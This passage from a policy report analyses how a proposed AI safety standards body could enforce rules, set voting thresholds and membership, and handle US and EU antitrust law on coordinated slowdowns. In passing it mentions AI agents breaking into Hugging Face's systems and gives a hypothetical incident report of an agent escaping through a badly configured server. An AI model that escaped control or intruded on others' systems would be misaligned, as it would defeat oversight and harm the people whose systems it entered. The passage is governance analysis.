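| Anthropic's agency | No, above set thresholds | The developer, unless lawmakers choose random assignment | Ban on new releases, and limits on existing models in extreme cases |
| OpenAI's stronger CAISI | No, for the most capable models | CAISI does the main tests | Unspecified penalties and lost federal business, but no block on release |
| Council on Foreign Relations article | Yes, until it signs a multi-year agreement | Public-interest institutions do the tests | Not assigned |
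| California's two laws | Yes | The developer, from an approved list | None for declining to take part |
| FRONTIER Act | No, above set thresholds | The developer, from a licensed list | Up to $1 million a day, or suspension in an emergency |

Hassabis's mandatory phase comes closest to having all three features, although he did not say which agency would supervise the body. Developers would have to pass the body's tests before selling a model, so they could not profit from releasing it early, and the body would not need a billion-dollar fine to deter them. His voluntary phase has only one of the three features, the body's own testers. The companies would therefore start with an arrangement nearer to Responsible Care and rely on a promise to move towards one like FINRA later.

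The FRONTIER Act falls short because developers choose their own verifiers. Its daily fine is also a weaker deterrent than it looks. If Alder refused a verifier access to protect a $500 million gain, it could hold out for more than a year before the fines exceeded the gain, even if it were certain to be caught. The power to suspend a model would be a stronger deterrent, but the bill reserves it for emergencies.

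SAFA is not yet certain to have any of the three features. Its planners could obtain some of them by contract. They could assign auditors to members instead of letting members choose, and require the auditors to test models as well as procedures. Each founder could also deposit a large sum with an independent trustee and forfeit the money if the founder broke the rules or resigned while under investigation, so that no member could escape a penalty by leaving. To deter Alder in the example above, the deposit would have to be more than $1 billion. The companies' willingness to put up anything near that amount would indicate how seriously they took the rules.

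## Who should be admitted and who should vote?

A standards body can effectively penalize only companies that belong to it or need something it controls. SAFA's founders could bind themselves by contract, but rules that covered only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would leave out Meta, xAI and the strongest Chinese developers. If the founders admitted all of those companies, the new members might vote down strict rules.

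Older technology consortia ease this conflict by letting far more companies use a standard than vote on it. Four of them, covering card payments, short-range radio, mobile networks and the internet, have very different rules about who can vote.

### How four consortia divide power

American Express, Discover, JCB International, Mastercard and Visa founded the Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council in 2006 to write common rules for protecting card data. The five founders share its ownership and governance equally, according to the council's *About Us* page. An executive committee of founders and "strategic members" sets its policy.

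Shops, banks and technology companies can pay to take part in the PCI Security Standards Council. According to the council's *Principal Participating Organization*, the annual fee for the higher of two tiers runs from $20,000 for a company with revenue under $100 million to $50,000 for one with more than $1 billion. Companies in this tier get priority for 26 seats on a board of advisors, whose members vote on new standards and major revisions. Merchants therefore have some say over the standards, but the card companies still control the council's direction.

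The council leaves punishment to the card companies, which each include the standard in their own compliance programmes. Their rules require the banks that process card payments to make merchants comply. If a merchant ignores the standard and thieves steal its customers' card numbers, the card company can fine the bank, and the bank's contract usually lets it recover the money from the merchant. A merchant that still refused to comply could lose the ability to take cards.

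The Bluetooth Special Interest Group (Bluetooth SIG) admits almost anyone but gives very few companies a vote. Under the bylaws of Bluetooth SIG (2024), only companies called Promoters vote on the group's affairs. There can be up to eight Promoters, or more if every existing Promoter agrees, and each appoints one director. Up to four more directors can come from the Associates, a lower tier of paying members, but the Promoters' directors must approve each one unanimously. Apple held an Associate seat from 2011 and became a Promoter in 2015. Bluetooth SIG announced that the six existing Promoters had unanimously welcomed it.

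Bluetooth SIG members normally get at least 60 days to review a draft specification before the board votes, and adoption requires the votes of four-fifths of the whole board. The SIG's *Board of directors* lists ten directors, so a specification needs eight votes and any three directors can block it.

In the Bluetooth SIG, an Adopter, the lowest tier of member, pays no dues but pays $12,000 each time it puts a product through qualification, the group's test of compliance. A large Associate pays $52,500 a year and half that fee for each product, according to the group's *Dues and fees* (2026). It would have to qualify nine products a year to recover its dues through the discount. An Associate that qualifies fewer is presumably paying for influence, since Associates can vote in the working groups that draft specifications.

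These rules still apply to a manufacturer that leaves the Bluetooth name off the box. Only members receive the group's patent licence, as Bluetooth SIG's *Do I need to be a member* explains, and a product must pass qualification before the licence protects it. The group checks more than 300 members' websites a month, and customs officers may seize products missing from its database. The board has suspended over 2,300 members, according to Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth enforcement program*. Charges for a failed audit reach only $14,500, but a suspended member cannot qualify new products.

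The Third Generation Partnership Project, or 3GPP, writes the specifications for mobile phone networks. Seven standards organisations run it jointly: two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, India, South Korea and the United States. 3GPP itself is not a legal entity. A company takes part by joining one of the seven organisations.

Under 3GPP's *Working Procedures* (2025), the technical groups try to reach consensus, meaning that no important group of interested parties persistently opposes a proposal on a substantial issue. If that fails, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71 percent of the votes cast. Members gain the right to vote by attending meetings and lose it if they miss them. A large corporation can hold several memberships through its subsidiaries, but at most 16 of them can vote on one question, and at most eight through the same standards organisation.

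If a small minority keeps objecting, the chair of a 3GPP group can also declare a "working agreement" that lets work continue. Any member can challenge the agreement before a deadline and force a vote. If fewer than 71 percent support it, the group must reverse every change it made under the agreement.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, has no formal membership. Anyone can take part, as an individual rather than as an employer's representative, according to *Why standards exist, and who writes them*, a guide to standards bodies. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by counting votes. The chair judges whether the group has dealt properly with each objection, which it can do without persuading the objector. A company therefore cannot buy votes, but one that pays twenty engineers to attend can make more arguments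 than a university that sends one.

| | PCI council | Bluetooth SIG | 3GPP | IETF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Companies involved in card payments | Any company | Members of seven standards organisations | Anyone, without membership |
| Tiers | Founders, strategic members, two levels of participant | Promoters, Associates, Contributing Adopters, Adopters | Standards organisations, market advisers, companies | None |
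| Annual fee | $20,000 to $50,000 for the higher level of participant | Free for Adopters; $3,500 to $52,500 for the two tiers above | Set by each standards organisation | None, though meetings charge for entry |
| How a standard passes | Vote by advisers, under a committee that sets policy | Four-fifths of the board | Consensus, or 71% of votes cast | Rough consensus |
| Patents | Less important, since the standard covers security practices | Members license one another | Members should declare essential patents and license them on fair terms | Participants must disclose patents they know cover their own proposals |
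| Certification | Assessors approved by the council | Every product must qualify | None by 3GPP itself | None |
| Sanctions | Card companies act through banks' and merchants' contracts | Suspension, audit charges, seizure by customs | Expulsion from the standards organisation ends membership | None for ignoring a standard |

### Why companies adopt a radio standard unprompted

A phone maker that ignored the Bluetooth specification would sell phones that could not connect to other companies' headphones, so nobody has to order it to comply. The incentive to comply grows as more companies adopt the standard, because there are more products to connect to.

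Once a few large companies have adopted a standard, the others follow for their own benefit. Suppose a phone maker would spend $30 million redesigning its phones to meet a standard, and would gain $10 million in sales for each rival that has already adopted it. If two rivals have adopted it, the maker would lose $10 million by redesigning. If four have, it would come out $10 million ahead, and if eight have, $50 million ahead.

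A rule that delays dangerous models works the other way, because each company that complies gives the others more reason to break it. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, would lose $40 million in sales by delaying a release for a month. Suppose also that each rival that delays leaves another $10 million in sales for Alder to take if it releases on time. Alder then gains $40 million by breaking the rule if none of its eight rivals obey it, and $120 million if they all do.

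Even the Bluetooth group cannot rely on self-interest alone. Manufacturers have a strong reason to follow the specification but a weaker one to pay $12,000 to prove that they have, since an unqualified product may connect just as well. This is presumably why the group needs audits, customs officers and thousands of suspensions. A safety test resembles this part of the Bluetooth system, where companies do not comply unprompted.

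Some of SAFA's planned work would still attract companies the way a radio standard does. If all developers gave outside testers access through the same software, testers could reuse their tools and developers would spend less time helping them. A common format for incident reports would also save work. SAFA's members will probably agree on these matters first, but that agreement would be poor evidence that they will accept limits on what they release.

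### Why payment cards are the closest match

Card security has the same weakness as AI safety. A shop that stores card numbers carelessly can still take payments, and much of the harm from a theft falls on cardholders and banks. The card companies therefore had to give shops a reason to comply with security standards, which they could do because most shops cannot afford to refuse their cards.

The council's founders also resemble SAFA's. They were a handful of direct competitors with overlapping security programmes, and a shop that accepted all five brands could have faced five sets of rules. They agreed on one set of rules and one pool of approved assessors but continued to handle enforcement themselves. SAFA could likewise write the rules and approve the auditors while companies with more leverage enforced them.

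The comparison with payment cards is weaker in one important respect, because card companies wrote rules mainly for merchants, whereas SAFA's founders would be writing rules for themselves. Visa loses little when a shop has to buy better software, but OpenAI could lose a great deal if a rule delayed its next model. The payment-card case shows how a few companies can impose a standard on thousands of others, but it is much less informative about whether they would restrain themselves.

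To copy the card companies' method, SAFA would need help from businesses that developers depend on and that would lose little by insisting on safety. Cloud providers are plausible candidates. Suppose Amazon, Google and Microsoft all required any customer training a very large model on their computers to have a SAFA-approved auditor test the model. A developer that refused would have to find another supplier or build its own data centres.

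Meta and xAI already have large data centres, so the clause would have little effect on them. Smaller developers, who are the most worried about exclusion, would find it hardest to avoid. Google and Microsoft compete with some of the developers that rent their computers, which would give those developers good reason to suspect their motives. A bank or an insurer that asked for the same audit would arouse less suspicion, but it could reach only the companies that wanted its services.

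### Which developers the rules should cover

Hassabis would decide which developers to cover by benchmark score. American states have used computing power and revenue instead.

Under California's SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a test based on spending $100 million on computing power, then amended it to use California's combination of computing and revenue thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 appears to take the same approach.

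Outsiders can estimate a model's training computation by multiplying its active parameters (those it uses for each piece of text) by the number of pieces of text in its training data, and by six. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pieces of text for its V3 model, released in December 2024. This gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the states' threshold, yet V3 was among the best open-weight models of its time.

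Most developers publish less than DeepSeek did, and the benchmark thresholds do not exist yet, so many of the entries below are estimates.

| Developer | Benchmark score | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Heavier duties under the state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Reportedly not in SAFA's first round | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| xAI | Probably | Probably | Yes, counting its owner, SpaceX | Probably |
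| Mistral (France) | Depends on where the line falls | Probably not | Probably not in 2025 | Probably not |
| Cohere (Canada) | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not in 2025 | Probably not |
| Chinese open-weight developers | The strongest could qualify | Not DeepSeek's V3; uncertain for later models | Yes for Alibaba; uncertain for smaller companies | Uncertain |

The choice of test could determine whether Meta is covered. According to 李, SAFA's planners expected Meta to be left out of the first round. A threshold high enough to exclude Meta would exempt a company that the state laws probably cover. It would also put SAFA's founders at a disadvantage, because Meta could release models while they waited for test results. The founders may therefore set the threshold lower. The Frontier Model Forum's test, a comparison with models at least a year old, would cover more companies.

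A benchmark comes closest to measuring what people are worried about, but nobody can run it until the model exists. A developer could also keep its score below the threshold, perhaps by training the model to refuse the relevant questions. Computing power is harder to disguise, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. A computing threshold could therefore require safeguards against accidents during training and internal testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. However, it misses efficient models like V3, and a developer can save computing power by training on the answers of a rival's stronger model.

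A developer's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are. Under SB 53, a start-up that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing would escape the heavier duties, however capable its model. The revenue test protects small companies from paperwork they cannot afford, but a joint body could do that by charging them lower fees.

A better rule would cover any developer that met either the computing or the benchmark test, and use revenue only to set each developer's fees. SAFA could apply part of this rule without a developer's consent. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so SAFA could test one from a Chinese company and publish the result without contacting the company. But it could do so only after release, when nobody could recall the downloaded copies.

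### How three founders can block a rule

Suppose an AI standards body has nine members with one vote each, and three of them are founders. The other six members want every frontier model to wait 30 days for testing, but the founders oppose the rule. It passes if it needs two-thirds of the votes, but the founders can block it if it needs 75 percent, because that takes seven votes.

| Share of votes needed | Votes needed out of nine | Members needed to block |
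|---|---|---|
| More than half | 5 | 5 |
| Two-thirds | 6 | 4 |
| 71% (as in 3GPP) | 7 | 3 |
| 75% | 7 | 3 |
| Four-fifths (as on the Bluetooth board) | 8 | 2 |
| All | 9 | 1 |

Small differences in the charter's wording can change the result. If it required "more than two-thirds", the founders would regain their veto, because six out of nine is exactly two-thirds. Abstentions can also change the result if the body counts only votes cast, as 3GPP does. If one of the six supporters abstains, support falls to five out of eight, or 62.5 percent, and the founders win even with a two-thirds threshold. If a founder abstains instead, support rises to six out of eight, and the proposed rule passes even with a 75 percent threshold.

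The founders might have a fair reason to want a veto. If the 30-day wait applied only to models above a high benchmark score, and only the founders had such models, the other six members could vote for the rule without having to wait themselves. They might also gain customers while the founders waited. One remedy would be to require two majorities, one of all the members and one of the members whose models the rule would affect. The founders could still block a rule that applied only to them, but at least two of them would have to agree to block it.

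High voting thresholds also favour the status quo. If Bluetooth's directors reject a new specification, the old one stays in force and radios keep working. An AI body that rejects its first safety test has no earlier test to fall back on, so its members can release their models untested.

The body could reverse this by letting a technical committee set the tests unless the board overruled it. A majority of all the directors on Bluetooth's board can veto a committee's action. If the AI body required two-thirds instead, the three founders would need three allies to stop a test. A committee with that much power could make expensive mistakes, so developers would need a quick way to appeal.

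Votes on punishment need different rules. The Bluetooth group can suspend a Promoter only if the directors of all the other Promoters agree. In a body run by three rivals, that rule would let one founder protect another by refusing to agree. If the nine-member body excluded the accused company and decided by simple majority, five of the remaining eight votes would be enough, and the other two founders could not block a suspension alone. A more useful Bluetooth bylaw lets the board go ahead without a director's vote if that director misses three meetings in a row at which the board was due to vote on the same question.

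### What independent directors change

Adding one independent director would not end the founders' veto under a 75 percent threshold. If the independent director sided with the other six members, they would have seven of ten votes, or 70 percent. If there were three independent directors and all sided with the six, they would have nine of 12 votes, exactly 75 percent, and the rule would pass.

In his essay, Hassabis promised only that the board would include independent experts, but he told Axios that independent members would hold a majority. Suppose the board has 19 directors, one from each of the nine companies and ten independents, and the independents vote together.

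| Share of votes needed | Votes needed out of 19 | Company votes the independents need |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 10 | 0 |
| Two-thirds | 13 | 3 |
| 75% | 15 | 5 |

With an independent majority on the board, the three founders could no longer block a rule by themselves at any of these thresholds. The nine companies together could still block a rule that needed two-thirds or 75 percent, but not one that needed a simple majority. A charter that promised an independent majority but required 75 percent for every important rule would therefore give the independents much less power than it seemed to.

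How independents get their seats matters just as much. Bluetooth's Associate directors come from outside the permanent members, known as Promoters, but any one Promoter can keep them off the board. Founders who chose independents this way would probably end up with people none of them found troublesome. An AI body could let scientific academies nominate some of the independents, and limit every independent to a single long term so that none had to please the companies to be reappointed.

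### Narrow or broad membership

The case for a small membership is strongest at the start. Three companies can settle a draft in weeks and discuss a dangerous flaw with less risk of a leak. They also do not have to weaken a rule to win the vote of a company that dislikes the whole idea. But a small membership covers fewer models and looks more like the cartel that Gomez described.

A body can decide separately which members may read and comment on a draft, which may vote on it, and which may see secret tests. Cohere, for example, could help write the rules for open-weight models without seeing the questions that testers use to check a model's knowledge of pathogens. Bluetooth's review period shows that a body can consult thousands of companies on a draft and still leave the decision to a small board.

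Being allowed to comment but not vote might not satisfy the companies left out. SAFA could offer full membership, including a vote, to every developer that passes a published admission test and accepts the rules. Bluetooth's Promoters are a poor model because any one of them can block a new company from the voting class indefinitely.

Fees can exclude companies too. The payment council charges its largest principal participants only two and a half times as much as its smallest. A company with $10 million in revenue would pay 0.2 percent of that, while one with $10 billion would pay 0.0005 percent. An AI body that had to pay for expensive tests should charge roughly in proportion to revenue. It should also let companies that only want to follow the standard join for free, as Bluetooth's standards body does.

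Public seats would represent people who bear the risks but do not build the models. Hospitals and banks could describe what a cyberattack would do to their systems, and a company like Hugging Face could explain what it needed to know when another company's agents broke in. Public directors would need their own paid technical staff. Otherwise they would depend on the developers to tell them whether a test was feasible. They might be most useful in pressing the body to publish embarrassing results.

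Two of 3GPP's rules could help an AI standards body include other countries. In the group that coordinates 3GPP's work, each of the seven standards organisations has one vote and a proposal needs five votes to pass, so the American organisation cannot impose or block anything alone. 3GPP's specifications must also include any option that a country's or region's regulations require, and the technical groups are not supposed to debate whether to include it. If an AI body adopted this second rule and Canada required an extra test for models sold to its hospitals, the body would add the test as a Canadian option, and American developers could not vote it down.

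Allied governments might prefer to have no vote. A minister who had voted for a safety test would find it awkward to criticise it later, and would share the blame if a dangerous model passed. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, sends representatives to 3GPP's coordinating group, where only the standards organisations vote. Britain's AI Security Institute could have a similar non-voting seat in an AI body, with a written right to see test results. The US government might still interfere, as it did for a time in 2026.

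Chinese developers would be harder to admit, because American officials would be unlikely to let a Chinese company see secret tests for cyber or biological weapons. China's standards organisation is a full partner in 3GPP, so Chinese and American companies vote on the same mobile specifications, but they cooperate there for a practical reason, which is that travellers expect their phones to work in both countries. No similar need would bring them together on AI safety. An AI body could instead publish its rules and let Chinese developers submit models for testing without giving them a vote. Those that wanted to sell to cautious customers abroad might accept, but the body could not put pressure on a developer that did not need such customers.

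## What the law lets rivals agree and a private body enforce

The founders of a standards body can choose its voting members, but American law limits what those members may adopt. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, including those about safety. If the government gives the body legal power, the Constitution also restricts what it can decide without a public agency.

### Agreements that courts ban outright and agreements they weigh

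Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every business contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court applies the section only to unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement between separate companies, so a developer that delays a model on its own judgement does not violate section 1, even if its rivals then do the same for their own reasons.

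Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they do not ask whether the agreement did harm or had a good purpose. The main ones are agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendant can then show that it also helps competition, for example by improving a product. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful agreement would have brought the same benefit. Plaintiffs usually lose rule-of-reason cases, so the court's choice of test strongly affects the outcome.

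Public safety is a weak defence for rivals who agree to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and said the argument belonged in Congress. Frontier developers would be making nearly the same argument if they claimed that competition forced them to release models too early.

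Developers could more safely argue that a shared test helps competition by letting customers compare products they cannot judge for themselves. But that defence fits poorly with a rule that mainly protects people who are not customers.

A company that loses a private antitrust case pays three times the damage. If ten million subscribers each lost $20 because developers illegally agreed to delay a model, the harm would be $200 million and the award would be $600 million. The subscribers could collect all of it from one developer, which would have no right under federal antitrust law to make the others contribute. The Justice Department can also prosecute the clearest violations as crimes, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years.

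### How companies turned standards against their rivals

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market, but in 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a version that had a time delay. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the society's boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society about devices with a delay. The society's staff passed the letter to the same chairman, who wrote the official answer. It implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

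The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The men had appeared to speak for the society, and the Court reasoned that only the society could take systematic steps to stop its volunteers from abusing its name. By the same reasoning, if an OpenAI engineer on a SAFA committee wrote an official reply implying that Cohere's models could not pass a test, SAFA might be liable even if its directors knew nothing about it.

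In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the abuse took place in an open vote. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. The code approved steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, and Indian Head wanted it to approve plastic conduit too. An expert panel agreed, but the members still had to vote on the proposal at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and its allies paid for 230 people to join the association and attend. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

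Allied had not broken the association's rules. It argued that it was only trying to influence the law, which companies may do even if they hope to hurt a competitor. The Court rejected this argument because the association was a private body whose members had money at stake, not a legislature. SAFA's founders may therefore lobby Congress for a rule that burdens Meta, but they would not have the same protection if they wrote the rule themselves and Congress later copied it.

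The two cases suggest several procedures for an AI body:

- No company's employee should interpret a rule when the answer will affect that company or its direct competitor.
- At least one person with no stake in the outcome should review every official interpretation, and the body should keep a record of who asked for it.
- Members should have to take part for some time before they can vote. 3GPP's attendance rule would have kept most of Allied's recruits from voting.
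- The body should publish its criteria, explain refusals in writing and let the rejected company appeal to people who did not make the original decision.

### The 2004 Act and the companies it leaves out

After *Hydrolevel* in 1982, standards bodies worried that one dishonest volunteer could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Under the Act, courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work, including its use of standards to assess products, under the rule of reason. If the body notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work, it pays only actual damages instead of triple damages. A body that defeats a frivolous claim can also recover its legal costs.

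To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests of the people affected, decide by consensus, and offer due process and appeals. A body that three rivals founded and controlled would probably not qualify. The Act also explicitly excludes the companies that take part in a standards body from its protection. In the example above, SAFA's liability would fall from $600 million to $200 million if it qualified, but OpenAI's would stay at $600 million. SAFA would have little money, so the subscribers' lawyers would sue the companies anyway.

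The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which the 2004 Act amended, gives similar protection to joint research ventures and extends it to the companies in them. Developers that built biological tests together might use it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to coordinated slowdowns from the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this protection only partial. The law generally does not protect an agreement that restricts a partner's other research, as a slowdown would.

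### A joint body's possible acts, from safest to riskiest

| Act | Legal risk | Main danger | Useful precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Low | Staff learn about rivals' unreleased products | Share methods without results or release plans |
| Sharing incident reports | Low if technical | Reports reveal how a rival will change its plans | Have independent staff remove commercial details |
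| Certifying auditors | Moderate | Approved auditors face too little competition | Publish criteria before approving anyone |
| Refusing to certify a rival | High if customers or suppliers insist on approval | Members keep a competitor out of the market | Independent decision, written reasons, appeal |
| Agreeing to delay releases | Highest | Court treats the delay as a limit on output | Government authority, or separate decisions by each company |

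Joint activities carry the least antitrust risk when they resemble something the authorities have already approved. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies this to model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques, but warns that discussions of release timing or training investment are riskier. For example, an incident report might explain that an agent escaped through a badly configured server. If it added that the developer would postpone its next model until March, rivals could use that to plan their own releases.

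The legal risk of refusing to certify a rival depends on how much the rival needs the certificate to compete. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas industry association denied a company's burner its seal of approval, and gas suppliers allegedly refused to supply anyone who used the burner. The Supreme Court allowed the company to sue. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court was more lenient towards a buying group that expelled a shop without a hearing, because nobody had shown that the group controlled anything the shop needed to compete.

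SAFA would therefore run a greater legal risk if other companies came to rely on its certificate. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all refused to rent computers to developers without SAFA's approval, a rejected developer would have a case much like *Radiant Burners*. The developer could hardly claim that rejection had harmed competition if nobody cared about the certificate.

Giving members better access than outsiders raises a similar problem. Companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's consortium for finding flaws in critical infrastructure, get exclusive access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article on AI and antitrust, cites an April 2026 ProMarket analysis arguing that this exclusive access could violate section 1. A standards body that let members see its tests months before other developers would invite the same complaint.

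### Agreements to slow down

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out a detailed scheme for delays. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, which pause related work. They study the danger, add safeguards and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes a developer pause, and identifies antitrust law as an obstacle.

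In the mildest version, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. If Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, publishes a dangerous result and its rivals each decide to stop, they have probably not violated section 1. In the second version, developers sign a contract to pause together, which gives a plaintiff written proof of an agreement. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who tells every developer to pause when one model fails. Using an auditor might not protect them, because a court can find that rivals agreed with one another if each made a deal with the same middleman knowing that the others would too. Only the fourth version, in which the law requires the pause, mostly avoids the antitrust problem.

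Holland & Knight thought a court would see a promise to slow capability development collectively very differently from a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The firm doubted that any safety argument could save an agreement that a court classed as a bare limit on output.

Some delays might fall outside that class. If SAFA's members agreed to a 30-day test before release, they could argue that the delay was only as long as the test required and that the test gave buyers useful information. A court might then apply the rule of reason. That argument would be much harder to make for a six-month freeze on training models above a certain size, whose only purpose would be to slow everyone down. Hassabis's suggestion that the body he proposes might coordinate a slowdown is closer to the freeze.

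A 1969 case shows why enforcers distrust even agreements with a public purpose. The US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. An AI slowdown would differ if it gave developers time to improve safety, but an agreement under which no developer had to spend more on safety than its rivals could easily hold safety work back.

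European law leads to similar conclusions. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, unless they bring benefits that consumers share, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standards agreement is normally lawful if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms. SAFA would have trouble meeting these conditions if it had three voting members and binding rules. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler, which reported the agreement, was not fined. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined cooperation between AI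 companies, mainly under EU law. They thought competition law could obstruct useful safety work, but that companies could reduce the risk by designing that work carefully.

### What officials and companies said in 2026

American companies had little official guidance on collaborating with competitors when the argument over a slowdown began, because the Justice Department and the FTC had withdrawn their guidelines in December 2024. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one after the comment period closed in May.

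In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his team talked "every single day" about balancing a strong AI industry with the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reportedly begun working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Assefi declined to comment on that effort but said the department monitored such matters.

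After Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver to discuss slowing down, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said on 15 September that his company did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google. He compared the work to safety cooperation among airlines, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, a Bloomberg report. He and Amodei may both be right, since Lehane's position is plausible for test methods and incident reports, while Amodei was also talking about the pace of development.

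The same day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He feared that they wanted barriers against new competitors. The Reuters report *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) noted that he was giving a personal opinion. The summary of Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao's Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), called the request "a ruse".

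Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to helping. On 17 September he said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to address AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The companies may have approached regulators after Woodward spoke, or they may have spoken to other officials.

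Former enforcers mostly agreed that safety work needed no exemption. Mondaq reported that Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said the law did not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thought that companies had more room for joint work than the argument over a waiver suggested. Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. Such a letter would help SAFA, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

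On 18 September, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, also known as xAI) in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claimed that the companies had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, noted that the complaint relied on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

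The claim looks difficult to prove on this evidence. Executives who praise an essay have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) plaintiffs have had to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. If a SAFA rule set a common delay, later plaintiffs would not face this difficulty. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be the same case. That ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

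The ordinary antitrust laws still apply, but as of early December neither the Justice Department nor the FTC was known to have brought a case under them over the safety talks. On 3 December the Justice Department issued a memo on corporate use of AI, saying it would not become a "general regulator" of the technology but promising to prosecute misconduct (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

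Congress could give the companies more certainty. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cited a Bloomberg report that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would protect information sharing, which is relatively safe, but not an agreement to delay releases.

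### Why government supervision can protect a private body

Informal encouragement from officials does not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that federal officials had known about their buying programme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity because Congress had specified how to get it. SAFA's founders therefore could not rely on White House officials having told them to agree on standards, nor could the six signatories of the White House accord rely on Trump's signature.

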